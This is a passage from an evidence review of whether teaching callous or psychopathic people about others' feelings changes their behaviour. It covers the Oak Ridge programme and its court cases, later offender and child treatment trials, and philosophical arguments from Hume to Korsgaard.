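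These alternatives matter because they could change a callous person's behavior. A student who cared nothing for pigs might still buy less ham because the film had disgusted him or because his friends had given it up. But if the class worked by appealing to students' concern for animals, he could understand the argument, agree that the pigs had suffered terribly, and still buy as much ham as before.

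## What happened when psychopathic offenders were put through intensive group therapy?

An ethics class may not change a callous student, but teaching callous people about feelings might make them more dangerous. The best-known evidence for this comes from Oak Ridge, a maximum-security psychiatric hospital in Penetanguishene, Ontario. In the 1960s and 1970s, some of its patients spent up to 80 hours a week in group therapy that they largely ran themselves.

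### The programme at Oak Ridge

Until the 1960s, Oak Ridge mostly held its patients for life and used sedatives, electroshock and sometimes brain surgery to make them easier to manage. A new superintendent, Barry Boyd, wanted to treat them so that they could eventually leave, and in 1965 he hired the psychiatrist Elliott Barker to develop a treatment programme. Former patients later sued, and the judgment, *Barker v. Barker* (Morgan, 2020), describes the programme in detail.

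Barker took the idea of a "therapeutic community" from the British psychiatrist Maxwell Jones, whose patients made decisions together and were supposed to learn to communicate and take responsibility for their actions. He took from the philosopher Martin Buber the idea that violent patients had lost the ability to talk openly with other people, and he thought the violence would fade if they regained it. So Barker was trying to improve people by giving them insight into themselves and one another.

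The hospital had too few staff for ordinary psychotherapy, and Barker came to see this as an advantage. Discussing patients' thoughts and feelings with them was the job of other patients, known as "teachers", so staff were not supposed to do it. Committees of patients recommended drugs and punishments, and patients decided how long someone stayed in restraints. Douglas Tate, a psychologist who directed the unit for a time, agreed in court that "nine times out of ten" the teachers were psychopaths.

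The doctors used drugs to break down patients' psychological defences. In one version, patients had injections twice a day for four days of an amphetamine and scopolamine, which can cause delirium. Barker reported hallucinations, vomiting and paranoia, and thought the most useful effects came in the anxious weeks afterwards. From 1967, patients also took LSD. Other patients watched over them, sometimes strapped to them at the wrist. In 1975 Gary Maier, the psychiatrist who had taken over from Barker, gave LSD to 26 men at once, and the attendants rebelled. Morgan notes that neither doctor wrote in detail about how patients would rebuild themselves once their defences had gone.

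Part of the programme took place in the "total encounter capsule", a soundproof, windowless room, 8 by 10 feet, with an exposed toilet and lights that never went off. Groups of naked men stayed there for up to eleven days, taking liquid food through straws in the wall while other patients watched through a one-way mirror. The programme often put men with schizophrenia together with psychopaths, in the hope that they would confront each other honestly. One former patient testified that when he was 14, he spent several days in the capsule cuffed to a convicted paedophile and murderer. Barker reported that 90% of participants found the capsule helpful, but they had good reason to tell him this even if it was untrue.

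Patients who broke the rules went to a disciplinary programme called MAPP ("Motivation, Attitude, Participation"). Some men were sent there for hitting people, and others for being suicidal or not talking enough. After several days alone in a bare cell, they sat on the floor with their legs straight out for sessions of about four hours. They could move only four times in a session, with permission from a fellow patient who served as a teacher. They needed 14 perfect days in a row to leave.

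Maier conceded that men who did not take part in treatment could expect to spend a decade or more in maximum security. He also agreed that he, Barker and Boyd had believed they could use the drugs and the capsule without patients' consent. Reginald Barker, a patient not related to the doctor, signed a letter to a newspaper praising the LSD programme. When a lawyer asked him at the trial whether he had thought LSD was a cure for psychopathy, he said it was "a cure to get me out of the hospital."

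### What the men did after release

Rice, Harris and Cormier (1992), in *Evaluation of a Maximum Security Therapeutic Community for Psychopaths*, compared 176 men who had spent at least two years in the programme with 146 offenders who had not, most of whom had gone to prison instead. The researchers matched the men on age, criminal history and the offence that led to their detention. They scored psychopathy from old files, with a cut-off of 25 on Hare's checklist, and used police and hospital records to find new offences over an average of 10.5 years.

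Treated and untreated men did about equally well overall, but this hid a difference between psychopaths and the others.

| Group | Any new offence, untreated | Any new offence, treated | Violent offence, untreated | Violent offence, treated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychopaths | 90% | 87% | 55% | 77% |
| Non-psychopaths | 58% | 44% | 39% | 22% |

The increase in violence among psychopaths made the study famous, but that finding is based on few people. According to Larsen, the study included 92 psychopaths, 46 of whom had been in the programme, so the gap of 22 percentage points amounts to about ten men.

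A rough confidence interval shows how uncertain the gap is. The standard error of a difference between two percentages depends on the percentages and the size of each group. Here it is

√(0.77 × 0.23 / 46 + 0.55 × 0.45 / 46) ≈ 0.096

or 9.6 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction, so it runs from about 3 to 41 points. If chance were the only source of error, the programme could have made psychopaths far more violent or hardly more violent at all. The calculation is only approximate, partly because neither 77% nor 55% corresponds to a whole number of men out of 46, so the groups may have been slightly different in size.

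The evidence is stronger that psychopaths and non-psychopaths fared differently. Violent reoffending was 22 percentage points higher among treated psychopaths than untreated ones, and 17 points lower among treated non-psychopaths than untreated ones, a difference of 39 points between the two effects. If each group of non-psychopaths had about 100 men, the confidence interval for that difference runs from about 16 to 62 points. But the same result could arise if the programme helped non-psychopaths and had little effect on psychopaths.

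### Did psychopaths learn to exploit people?

Rice and colleagues suggested that all the men had learned about other people's feelings and gained social skills, but that non-psychopaths used this knowledge to treat people better while psychopaths used it to manipulate and exploit them. This fits the simple model from the first section, in which insight can help a callous person find victims.

One finding seems to support this explanation. Psychopaths behaved worse than other patients during the programme but were just as likely to reach positions of trust and be recommended for early release. They may have learned to say what staff and other patients wanted to hear. But they could have had this skill when they arrived. Patients also had a lot of power over one another at Oak Ridge, so a domineering man might have reached a position of trust without deceiving anyone.

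This explanation remains untested because the study did not measure whether psychopaths became better at reading or manipulating people. It also doesn't fit the pattern of offences well. If the programme had mainly taught manipulation, we might expect more fraud and less need for force. The explanation is still possible, since a violent man could use charm to get a victim alone. However, treated psychopaths were no more likely than untreated ones to commit any new offence, though 90% of the untreated men did, which left little room for an increase.

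Anger is a more direct explanation for the violence. Larsen quotes Jim Motherall, a psychopathic patient who left Oak Ridge in 1976 and later committed several violent offences. Motherall said he hated the people who had treated him and could no longer control his anger. His account can't show that anger explains the whole group's results, but it is a reason not to assume that these men became violent because they understood people better.

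Abuse alone does not easily explain why non-psychopaths did better after the programme than similar men who had not been through it. The non-psychopaths in the programme lived under the same rules as the psychopaths, and many were presumably given the drugs or put in the capsule too. Psychopaths may have reacted differently to the same treatment, or they may have received more of its harshest parts.

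Skeem, Monahan and Mulvey (2002), in *Psychopathy, Treatment Involvement, and Subsequent Violence Among Civil Psychiatric Patients*, point out that psychopaths were more likely to be sent to the disciplinary programme, presumably MAPP, and to seclusion. Men who received more of these punishments were more likely to reoffend. Apparently nobody has checked whether the therapy programme still predicts violence after adjusting for the punishments. Even that would not show whether punishment made the men more violent, because a man who attacks people in hospital is probably more likely to attack people outside, whether or not anyone punishes him.

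Psychopaths may also have become more practised at controlling people without understanding their feelings any better. Those who worked as teachers spent months or years deciding when other men could move and whether to restrain them. They could have excused this with Barker's claim that force was a legitimate way to treat people who did not recognise that they were ill.

Long confinement could also have done some of the damage. Reginald Barker spent ten years at Oak Ridge, and Motherall said he could not function on the street when he got out. But most of the comparison men had been in prison, which also leaves people poorly prepared for life outside. And confinement does not explain why the non-psychopaths did better, unless they coped with it more easily.

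The treated and untreated men may also have differed from the start, since matching on age and criminal record leaves out a great deal, including mental illness. Such a difference could explain the results if it was not the same for psychopaths as for the other men. For example, men with low psychopathy scores might have been more likely to have schizophrenia in the hospital than in prison, while the hospital's psychopaths might have been unusually violent. If the hospital had simply taken more dangerous men overall, both treated groups should have looked worse. Scoring psychopathy from files adds another source of error, since hospital staff may have recorded different things than prison staff did.

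Anger and harsher punishment seem at least as plausible as the exploitation explanation, and more than one of these could have contributed. A better test would have measured how well each man could read other people before and after the programme. The researchers' explanation would be much more convincing if the psychopaths who improved most also committed the most new crimes, particularly crimes that relied on winning someone's trust.

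### What the courts decided

Larsen cites a 2017 ruling in which a Canadian judge compared the treatment to torture, but Ontario's Court of Appeal reversed that ruling in 2018 and ordered a trial.

Morgan, who heard the case, ruled in June 2020 that the programmes mixed treatment with experiment, were "unproven and ultimately ineffective", and violated the ethical standards of the time. He held the province liable to all 28 plaintiffs, in most cases together with one or both of the doctors. He found that 18 plaintiffs had suffered some long-term harm and the other ten only short-term harm. The awards ranged from $1,000 to $2.7 million (McKiernan, 2022, *Court of Appeal decision ‘monumental victory’ for psychiatric patients*).

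In July 2022 the Court of Appeal upheld most of these findings. It agreed that the defendants had breached their fiduciary duty to act in the patients' interests. It overturned the findings of assault, upheld those of battery for only some of the plaintiffs, and set aside the judgment for one man. The defendants tried to appeal again, but on 30 March 2023 the Supreme Court of Canada declined to hear the case, according to its docket for *His Majesty the King in Right of Ontario v. Reginald Barker* (2023).

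The courts did not decide whether the programme had made psychopaths more violent. The plaintiffs were not a random sample of patients, and some had schizophrenia rather than psychopathy. Morgan looked at each man's history and concluded that the programme had changed the course of some lives but not others.

The rulings do affect what we can learn from the study. The results at Oak Ridge are a poor guide to ordinary therapy, which does not involve delirium, handcuffs or days in a locked room with naked strangers. Rice and colleagues concluded only that this kind of therapeutic community was wrong for serious psychopathic offenders. Others drew a much broader conclusion, and some treatment programmes began turning away anyone with a high psychopathy score.

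### Has therapy made psychopaths worse anywhere else?

In 2004 D'Silva and colleagues reviewed 24 studies on whether treatment makes psychopaths worse. They could not tell, mainly because most of the studies had no adequate control group. Psychopaths reoffend more than others even without treatment, so without a control group, a higher rate after treatment doesn't show that the treatment made them worse.

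Ogloff and colleagues studied 80 patients at a more conventional therapeutic community in Saskatoon, which had professional supervision and used none of the capsule's methods. Psychopaths were less motivated and improved less than patients with low psychopathy scores. They also stayed for an average of 104 days, compared with 242 days for the low scorers. These findings suggest that psychopaths benefited less from the programme, perhaps partly because they spent less time in it, but not that it harmed them.

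Skeem and colleagues describe a second study that suggested treatment could have harmful effects, although Larsen writes that the Oak Ridge study is the only evidence anyone cites for them. In this second study, Hare and colleagues followed 278 men from seven English prisons, some of whom had taken short courses in anger management and social skills. Total psychopathy scores made no difference to how men did after the courses. But among men who scored high on the callous and manipulative traits of Factor 1, 86% of those who took a course were reconvicted within two years, compared with 59% of those who did not.

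This is weaker support than it first appears for the idea that callous people misuse social skills, because education and job training had similar results, and job training is unlikely to teach anyone to exploit people's feelings. A more plausible explanation is that the callous men who took courses differed from those who did not. Some may have signed up to impress the authorities and been more committed to crime all along. The researchers did not assign men to courses at random, so they could not rule this out.

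Seto and Barbaree (1999) studied more than 200 imprisoned sex offenders in Ontario who had taken part in group treatment. The programme taught each man to identify the thoughts, feelings and actions that had led up to his offence, and to plan how to avoid repeating them. Men who scored above the group's median for psychopathy and behaved well in treatment were more than five times as likely to commit a serious new offence as the rest of the group. Seto and Barbaree warned officials not to rely on good behaviour in treatment when deciding what to do with such men.

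Many people took this study as a repeat of the Oak Ridge result, but it had no untreated group and so could not show that treatment had harmed anyone. It was about whether good behaviour in treatment is a sign of real change. The median psychopathy score was only 15, so many of the "psychopathic" men scored far below the usual cut-off.

The finding was not replicated in a longer follow-up. In 2005 Barbaree reanalysed the same men's outcomes using better records, a cut-off of 25 and an average follow-up of 62 months instead of 32. Among psychopaths, 34% of those who had behaved well in treatment seriously reoffended, compared with 30% of those who had behaved badly, which is not a reliable difference. A year later, Langton and colleagues expanded the sample to 418 men and found the opposite of the original result. Psychopaths who had behaved badly in treatment committed new sexual offences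 sooner and more often than those who had behaved well.

Good behaviour in treatment is therefore weak evidence about a psychopath's future conduct and weaker evidence about his values, but there is no good reason to treat it as a warning sign. Some later programmes, covered in the next section, had better results with psychopathic offenders, so it is also hard to argue that therapy in general makes them worse.

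### Teaching sex offenders about their victims

Treatment can have disappointing results even when the methods are not extreme and the participants are not psychopathic. The Core Sex Offender Treatment Programme was for many years the main group treatment for sex offenders in English and Welsh prisons. One of its aims was to increase participants' empathy for their victims, partly through role-plays in which a man imagined his offence from the victim's point of view.

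In 2017 Mews, Di Bella and Purver evaluated the prison-based Core Sex Offender Treatment Programme for the Ministry of Justice. They compared 2,562 men who had taken part with 13,219 statistically matched sex offenders who had not. Over an average of about eight years, 10% of the treated men committed another sexual offence, compared with 8% of the others.

With so many men, the gap is unlikely to be due to chance, but hidden differences between the groups could still explain it. Prison records may not capture how strongly a man is attracted to children, for example, and men with stronger attractions may have been more likely to enter treatment. Mews and colleagues also suggested that hearing other men describe their offences might have made sexual offending seem more normal.

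The programme did not select men for psychopathy, so its results are weak evidence about callous people in particular. The evaluation also assessed the programme as a whole, so it can't isolate the effect of the lessons about victims. Those lessons may have helped some men whose other experiences in the group made them worse. Or they may have taught men to describe a victim's suffering accurately without making them care more about it.

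## Which treatments work, and what do they change?

Most later programmes for psychopathic offenders had a more modest aim than Oak Ridge, which was to stop violent men from hurting people, whether or not the men became any warmer. Such a programme can succeed without improving anyone's values. Researchers have rarely checked whether the men came to care more about other people, which is harder to measure than new convictions.

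### Sixty years of weak evidence

In 1978 Suedfeld and Landon wrote that a chapter on effective treatment should be the shortest in any book about psychopathy. Salekin challenged this pessimism in 2002 by pooling 42 studies from the previous sixty years. On average, about 62% of treated patients benefited, compared with 20% of untreated people.

Olver's review *Treatment of psychopathic offenders* reports a 59% success rate for psychoanalysis, which tries to give patients insight into their hidden motives. Cognitive behavioural therapy, which teaches people to notice and change habits of thought and action, had a rate of 62%. Therapeutic communities had a rate of 25%, hardly better than no treatment.

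We can't trust the impressive figure for psychoanalysis as evidence for the value of self-understanding. Some of the studies described a single patient, and therapists are probably more likely to write about patients who got better. Only eight of the 42 studies had an untreated control group. Most did not use Hare's checklist or any other well-tested measure, so many of the patients might not count as psychopaths today. *The Psychological Treatment of Psychopathy* (2018) points out that the choice of definition affects how well a treatment seems to work. The criteria for success also varied between studies, and included fewer convictions, more anxiety or just seeming "less sociopathic".

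Salekin concluded that there was "little scientific basis" for believing psychopathy to be untreatable. That conclusion is fair, but it doesn't mean anyone had found a treatment. In 2010 Salekin and two colleagues reviewed 13 studies with clearer definitions and more relevant outcomes. The benefits tended to be small and were generally greater for children and adolescents than for adults.

### Reducing violence without curing callousness

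The psychologist Stephen Wong has proposed a two-component model for treating psychopathic offenders. One component deals with the problems behind Factor 2, such as drug use, criminal friends, poor control of anger and the belief that crime is acceptable. Staff treat these much as they would in any other high-risk offender. The other deals with Factor 1 traits, which staff manage as obstacles to treatment without trying to give the offender a conscience. For example, if a man flatters one nurse and threatens another, the staff compare notes, enforce the same rules and try to keep him in the programme.

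Some evidence supports the model. Factor 2 traits decline with age, especially after 40, while Factor 1 traits seem to stay much the same. Olver and Riemer also note in *Psychopathy, Protective Factors, and Recidivism* that the lifestyle and antisocial facets predict reoffending particularly well. But the evidence on age comes from comparing people of different ages, so it can't rule out that a treatment could change Factor 1.

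Callousness makes treatment harder. In a Canadian prison programme for violent men, those who scored highest on the affective facet changed least. In a programme for sex offenders, men who scored high on this facet felt less of a bond with their therapists and were less likely to complete treatment.

Several Canadian programmes have followed the general approach behind the model. They match the amount of treatment to a man's risk, focus on changeable causes of crime, and teach practical skills through cognitive behavioural methods. Intensive programmes of this kind usually take 10 to 15 hours a week for eight or nine months.

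| Programme | Participants | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clearwater | 156 sex offenders | Men who changed more against men who changed less | More change went with less sexual and violent reoffending |
| Aggressive Behavioural Control | 152 violent offenders | Men who changed more against men who changed less | Each extra point of change went with a 10% lower risk of violent reoffending |
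| Aggressive Behavioural Control | 32 psychopathic men | 32 similar men who had no treatment | Similar reconviction rates, but much shorter new sentences in total |
| Regional Treatment Centre, Kingston | 42 psychopathic sex offenders | 20 men whose assessed risk had fallen against 22 whose risk had not | 30% against 50% committed new violent offences |

Among the psychopathic men at Clearwater, those who changed more were less likely to be violent later (r = −.40). "Change" here mostly means shifts in things like anger and attitudes to crime, which researchers scored from the men's files. Sewall and Olver (2019) found a similar pattern in a larger group of 302 men from the same programme.

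These correlations show that some psychopathic men improve and then behave better, but they are weaker evidence that treatment was responsible. A man who wants to stay out of prison may work harder in the programme and also avoid crime after release, and he might have avoided it without treatment. The same problem affects the finding that violent reoffending was a third lower among psychopathic men who completed Clearwater than among those who dropped out. The Kingston difference amounts to about five men and could easily be due to chance.

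Even if treatment caused the improvement, it may not have worked for every kind of psychopath. Sewall and Olver (2018), in *Sexual offender treatment outcomes among psychopathy subtypes*, divided psychopathic men into a "classic" and an "aggressive" variant. Aggressive-variant men who lowered their risk in treatment were less violent afterwards, but the study found no reliable relation between lowered risk and later violence in the classic variant. However, splitting the men into smaller groups makes it easier to miss a real effect in one of them.

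The study with an untreated group is the most informative. Treated men were about as likely as untreated men to be reconvicted, and they reoffended about as often and as soon. But their new sentences totalled only a little over half as much time, which suggests that their crimes were less serious. With 32 men in each group, a few very long sentences could make a large difference. If the effect is real, it is worth having, since a burglary does less harm than a stabbing, though we can't tell from it whether the men cared more about their victims.

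There is little other evidence of this quality. Ribeiro da Silva, Maçãs de Carvalho and Garofalo (2024), in *Treatment of youth and adults with psychopathic traits detained in forensic settings*, searched for studies that compared specialised therapy with the usual treatment. They found only one study of adults. It had 64 participants and found less serious reoffending but no fall in reoffending overall, so it appears to be the study discussed above. The shortage may be because violence prevention researchers often ignore psychopathy. Many reviews of violence prevention programmes don't address it, according to *Psychopathy is a neglected public health problem*.

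Chromis, an English prison programme for highly psychopathic violent men, also tries to reduce violence rather than change personality. An early evaluation by Tew and colleagues in 2012 covered only a handful of men and had no comparison group, so it can't show whether Chromis works.

### Training attention

Response modulation theory holds that psychopaths overlook other people's distress because they focus too narrowly on their goals. If so, they may benefit from practice at noticing more. In *Altering the Cognitive-Affective Dysfunctions of Psychopathic and Externalizing Offender Subtypes*, Baskin-Sommers, Curtin and Newman (2015) tried this with two groups of male prisoners. The psychopathic group scored high on both factors of Hare's checklist. The "externalizing" group scored high on Factor 2 but lower on Factor 1, and such men tend to overreact to insults and temptations.

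The researchers designed a set of computer exercises for each group. One set trained men to notice information outside their immediate goal, and the other trained them to stay in control when something provoked or tempted them. Half of the men did the exercises that matched their problem, and the other half did those meant for the other group. Everyone trained for an hour a week for six weeks. This design rules out extra attention from staff as the explanation for any difference between men who had the right training and men who had the wrong one.

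Training that matched a man's problem improved his performance on the exercises and on other laboratory tasks, including tests of how strongly he startled when expecting something unpleasant and how much irrelevant information distracted him. The results are promising for the theory, but none of these tasks involves hurting or helping anyone. The final analysis also left out 21 of the 124 men who started, some because they had moved to another prison and others because their results were unusual.

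Training in recognizing frightened faces might lead a thief to give back a handbag if his victim's fear bothered him. It might also just make a con man better at spotting when a victim was getting suspicious. To find out which is more common, researchers would need to follow trained men after their release.

### Learning to understand minds

*Mentalization for Offending Adult Males (MOAM)* (Fonagy, Yakeley and colleagues, 2020) describes the strongest trial of teaching offenders to understand other people's minds. Mentalising means making sense of what people do in terms of what they think, feel and want. Fonagy and colleagues argue that it normally prevents violence, because it is hard to attack someone while imagining what they are going through. In their theory, some men's ability to mentalise is fragile, and they lose it when they feel rejected or disrespected.

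Suppose a man says hello to a friend in a pub and the friend doesn't answer. The man decides his friend despises him and punches him. In mentalisation-based treatment, the therapists would ask him to describe what he felt just before the punch. The other men in the group might ask how he knew what his friend was thinking, and suggest that the friend hadn't heard him. The aim is for him to ask himself these questions the next time he feels insulted. So the treatment combines insight into others with insight into oneself.

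The trial included 313 men at 13 probation sites in England and Wales, all with antisocial personality disorder and a recent record of aggression. Half had ordinary probation, which could include other treatment such as anger management. The other half had ordinary probation plus a year of therapy, with a 75-minute group session every week and a 50-minute individual session every month. Two clinicians ran each group of up to eight men.

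The main outcome was an aggression score, based on interviews about how often a man had shouted, broken things, or attacked other people or himself. More serious acts counted for more. The two groups started with similar average scores, 158 in the therapy group and 169 in the control group. After 12 months the averages were 90 and 186, an effect size of 0.74. We shouldn't convert this effect size into percentages by assuming a bell curve, because the scores don't follow one. The spread in the therapy group was 126, larger than the average, and nobody can score below zero, so many men must have had low scores while a few had very high ones.

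This is a large improvement in conduct, but it may not have lasted. The gap between the groups, adjusted for starting scores, shrank from 73.5 points at 12 months to 25.4 points at 24 months, when it could have been due to chance (p = .16). The Mental Elf's *Mentalisation-based therapy for anti-social personality disorder shows promise* also reports that the therapy made no difference to the number of recorded offences over three years. Men who had been in therapy did commit 46% fewer offences in the third year, which might be a delayed benefit, but it is odd that a benefit would appear in criminal records after the difference in aggression had shrunk.

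A lot of data was also missing. According to The Mental Elf, researchers measured aggression at 12 months in only half of the therapy group and 44% of the control group. *Cost-effectiveness of a mentalisation-based treatment for antisocial personality disorder* (Barrett, Simes and colleagues, 2026) reports even fewer measurements, 108 out of 313 men. If calmer men in the therapy group were more likely to turn up for interviews, the therapy would look better than it was. Police records don't depend on anyone turning up, so the disappointing result for offences is harder to dismiss. But men in the control group seem to have spent more time in prison, where they had less opportunity to offend. Among the 53 men with complete data, the control group averaged 7.0 months in custody over two years and the therapy group averaged 4.5.

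Even if the therapy worked, insight may not be the reason. Men in the therapy group had a year of regular contact with two clinicians and several other men who were trying to change, and the control group had no equivalent. The men in therapy also practised pausing before reacting. A different kind of group therapy with the same amount of contact might have worked just as well. *A randomised controlled trial of mentalization-based treatment versus structured clinical management* (Bateman, O’Connell and colleagues, 2016) used a fairer comparison of this sort. But its patients also had borderline personality disorder, which involves intense and unstable emotions, very different from cold indifference.

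The researchers did find some evidence that insight helped, since the treatment seemed to reduce aggression partly by making men less uncertain about their own and other people's mental states. However, they planned to measure this uncertainty with a questionnaire, and a man can become more certain about what others think without becoming more accurate. The men might also have started to find people less confusing because they were calming down for other reasons.

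The therapy may not work as well for psychopaths. The researchers chose men with antisocial personality disorder, and many men with this diagnosis are not highly psychopathic. They also screened out men who weren't motivated enough for group treatment, which probably excluded some of the most callous. The theory behind the therapy is about men who lose track of what other people think and feel when they are upset. A blackmailer who calmly uses his victim's fears doesn't have this problem, so the treatment would not give him an ability he lacks.

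A callous person who understands others might still need a reason to use that understanding kindly. Ünver (2025) found that people who were more motivated to think about mental states tended to have fewer psychopathic traits. This fits the idea that psychopaths lack the motivation for empathy more than the ability, but it is only a correlation.

### Teenagers

The Mendota Juvenile Treatment Center in Wisconsin takes boys who are too violent or disruptive for ordinary youth prisons. Its staff use what they call a decompression model, which tries to reverse a cycle in which a boy defies a guard, the guard punishes him, and the boy becomes more defiant. After enough rounds, he has little left to lose and may care only about defeating the staff. At Mendota, staff keep up close contact with boys even after an attack, and boys can quickly earn privileges by behaving well.

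In 2006, Caldwell and colleagues published a study of 141 young offenders with high scores on the youth version of Hare's checklist. Those sent to ordinary institutions were more than twice as likely to be violent again within two years as those treated at Mendota. The researchers did not assign the boys at random, but the difference remained when they adjusted for this. The Mendota results are the most encouraging evidence that highly psychopathic young people can become less violent. But a boy might behave better because good behaviour now benefits him, without caring any more than before about the people he used to hurt.

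Other studies have measured the callous-unemotional traits themselves. Waaler, Bergseth and colleagues (2024), in *Identification of treatment elements for adolescents with callous unemotional traits*, found eight controlled studies with 1,290 teenagers. Most compared family therapy or group training with the usual services. The traits usually fell a little more in the treated groups, but few of the differences were statistically significant.

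The results also depended on who answered the questions. The largest study, in England, tested multisystemic therapy, an intensive treatment that involves the whole family. When treatment ended, parents reported a larger fall in callousness with this therapy than with the usual services (d = 0.37), but a year or so later the advantage had almost disappeared (0.07). In the teenagers' own answers, the advantage grew from 0.12 to 0.27 over the same period.

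A study of emotional skills training had even more confusing results. It took place at a military-style camp for teenagers who had dropped out of school or might do so. Six weeks after the training, participants described themselves as much less callous than the control group did, relative to where they had started (d = 0.84). But at 12 weeks, their parents or carers reported a change of about the same size towards more callousness (d = 0.86). Perhaps the teenagers had learned what a caring person would say, or the results may just be unreliable, because the study was small and not randomised.

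In a study of cognitive behavioural therapy for teenagers, those with high psychopathy scores improved while those with low scores got worse. We would expect this even if the treatment did nothing, because people who score unusually high or low on a test tend to score closer to the average the next time. Ribeiro da Silva and colleagues also found mixed results for young people in custody. One study found that treatment reduced psychopathic traits, and another found no difference from the control group.

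### Young children

Callous traits may be easier to change in small children. Perlstein and colleagues combined studies of treatments for disruptive behaviour in children with an average age of about 10. According to Waaler and colleagues, Perlstein's group found no overall effect on callous-unemotional traits, but the traits fell when treatment included training for parents, even after adjusting for the children's ages. Treatment also improved callous children's behaviour, though it was worse than other children's both before and after treatment.

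Ordinary parent training relies partly on mild punishments such as time-out, which may have little effect on a fearless child. *Treatment Outcomes of Children with Primary Versus Secondary Callous-Unemotional Traits* (Fleming, Neo and colleagues, 2023) tested a version of parent-child therapy designed for callous children. It had 21 weekly sessions in three stages, although families often missed a week. A therapist first coached the parent to be warm and responsive while playing with the child. Then the parent learned to set limits calmly, using both time-out and tokens that the child could exchange for rewards. Finally, parent and child practised recognising sadness and fear, first in photographs of faces and then in role-play and real conversations.

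The study included 45 Australian children aged 3 to 7. Their behaviour and their scores for callous-unemotional traits both improved. Among the less anxious children, these scores fell by about 0.14 points a week, or roughly 5 points over an average course of treatment, which is about half of the spread in scores before treatment. Three months after treatment, 58% of the less anxious children who had completed it were below the cut-off for high callous-unemotional traits, compared with 36% of the more anxious ones.

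But the children's affective empathy did not reliably improve. It rose by about 0.06 points a week (p = .062), so the total rise over the course of treatment was roughly a fifth of the starting spread in scores. It is strange for children to become less callous without being more moved by other people's feelings. The questionnaire on callous traits also covers things such as guilt and effort at school, so a child could score better by trying harder in class. The empathy questionnaire, which Fleming and colleagues note other researchers have criticised, might also have missed a real change.

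All the children in this analysis had the treatment, so we don't know how much they would have improved without it. The researchers chose them when their scores were high, and many would probably have scored lower later even without treatment. The parents who did all the ratings had also put months of effort into the therapy. In a small randomised trial that supplied some of the children, the adapted therapy reduced rule-breaking more than ordinary parent-child therapy did, but it was no better for tantrums and disobedience.

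Some evidence suggests that emotional insight adds to the effect of parent training at this age. Waaler and colleagues describe research in which callous children improved more in empathy and conduct when therapists combined parent training with lessons in recognising emotions than when they used parent training alone. The lessons may have worked because the children were young enough to start caring about what they noticed. It may also have helped that parents and children spent time looking at each other's faces and talking about feelings.

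### Reward, skill and relationships

There is stronger evidence that treatment changes how callous people behave than that it changes what they care about. The evidence that it can make people less callous is strongest for young children whose parents take part.

The more successful programmes usually combine several methods, and no study has properly separated their effects. Reward is probably one of the important methods. *Impaired processing of threat in psychopathy*, a meta-analysis of studies of male offenders, found that people with high Factor 1 scores respond abnormally to threats. It suggests that unpleasant consequences may not teach them much, so therapists need other methods, such as the privileges at Mendota and the tokens in parent-child therapy. Like the factory owner's fine in the first section, such rewards could improve the conduct of someone who gives no weight to other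 people.

Teaching practical skills probably helps too. Most of the programmes for teenagers that Waaler and colleagues reviewed taught communication skills and helped participants set goals, although that doesn't prove these methods work. Changing how people think about crime may also help. Augustyn and Olver (2024), in *Therapeutic and risk relevance of psychopathy and general criminal attitude change*, followed 212 men for an average of almost 13 years after they left a prison programme for sex offenders. Men who became less inclined to excuse breaking the law reoffended less, even after the researchers took their psychopathy scores into account. This might be a change in values, but a man could also stop making excuses because he realised that crime was ruining his own life.

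Relationships may matter most for changing callousness itself. Olver, Stockdale and Riemer (2023) studied 317 men in a programme for sex offenders and found that those who worked better with their therapists lowered their risk of reoffending more. More psychopathic men had weaker working relationships. Good relationships may have helped the men change, or men who were already changing may have got on better with their therapists.

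A boy at Mendota who comes to like one member of staff has a new reason not to attack her, and he now cares about at least one person's welfare besides his own. He may still feel nothing for strangers. Researchers could test whether his concern spreads by giving boys like him repeated chances to share money with staff, other boys and strangers.

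## Could reasoning alone make a callous agent care?

Where the treatments in the last section worked, they did so through rewards, practice and relationships as much as through argument. Some philosophers think argument alone should be enough to make someone care, if they can follow it all the way. Others think a person could follow every argument, learn every fact and still care about nobody.

### Hume: reason serves our desires

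David Hume's *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40) contains the classic argument that reason alone cannot move us to act. Hume thought we can learn by reasoning what is true and what causes what, but that neither kind of knowledge moves us unless we already want something. For example, a man who learns that there is bread in the cupboard will get up to fetch it if he is hungry, but not otherwise.

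Hume applied this to morality:

1. Moral convictions can move people to act.
2. Reason alone can't move anyone to act.
3. So moral convictions do not come from reason alone.

Hume allowed that we can call a desire unreasonable if it depends on a false belief, as when someone wants to flee from a ghost, or if it leads us to choose means that won't work. But even then the mistake is in the belief. He concluded that it isn't contrary to reason to prefer the destruction of the whole world to a scratch on one's finger.

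In the simple model from the first section, reasoning corrects an agent's estimates but doesn't change w, the weight the agent puts on other people's welfare. Hume thought nearly everyone has some sympathy, which reasoning can direct towards people they had overlooked. But if someone had no sympathy at all, reasoning would have nothing to direct.

The second premise is the controversial one. People often seem to act just because they have realised something, as when a driver remembers a promise and turns the car round. Humeans reply that the driver must already have wanted to keep promises. The philosopher Thomas Nagel pointed out in *The Possibility of Altruism* (1970) that this reply proves little, because the driver's desire to go back may result from seeing a reason to do so.

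### Kant and his successors

In the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), Immanuel Kant imagined a man who is cold by temperament and indifferent to other people's suffering, but helps them because he sees that it is his duty. Kant thought this help had more moral worth than help that comes from natural kindness. So he believed that reason could make a callous man act well, and from a good motive.

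Kant's test is to ask whether you could will that everyone act on the principle you are acting on. Someone who refuses to help others can imagine a world where nobody helps anyone, but Kant thought such a person could not will that world, because he will sometimes need help himself. An obvious objection is that a rich and healthy man might accept the risk of needing help and not getting it.

Nagel's argument starts from prudence. You have a reason today to prevent a toothache next year, even if you feel no concern about it now, because next year's pain will be as real as today's. Other people's pain is as real as yours. Nagel argued that if you think only your own pain gives you a reason to act, you are failing to see yourself as one person among many. However, an egoist can reject this conclusion without clearly missing any fact. He can accept that your toothache is real and gives you a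 reason to see a dentist, but deny that it gives him a reason to do anything.

Christine Korsgaard tries to close this gap in *The Sources of Normativity* (1996). People can step back from a desire and ask whether to act on it. Korsgaard argues that whenever we decide something is worth doing, we treat our own capacity to choose as a source of value. She also argues that reasons are public, like the meanings of words, so consistency requires us to value the same capacity in others. Critics mostly attack the step from oneself to others, since a tyrant seems able to value his own choices and nobody else's.

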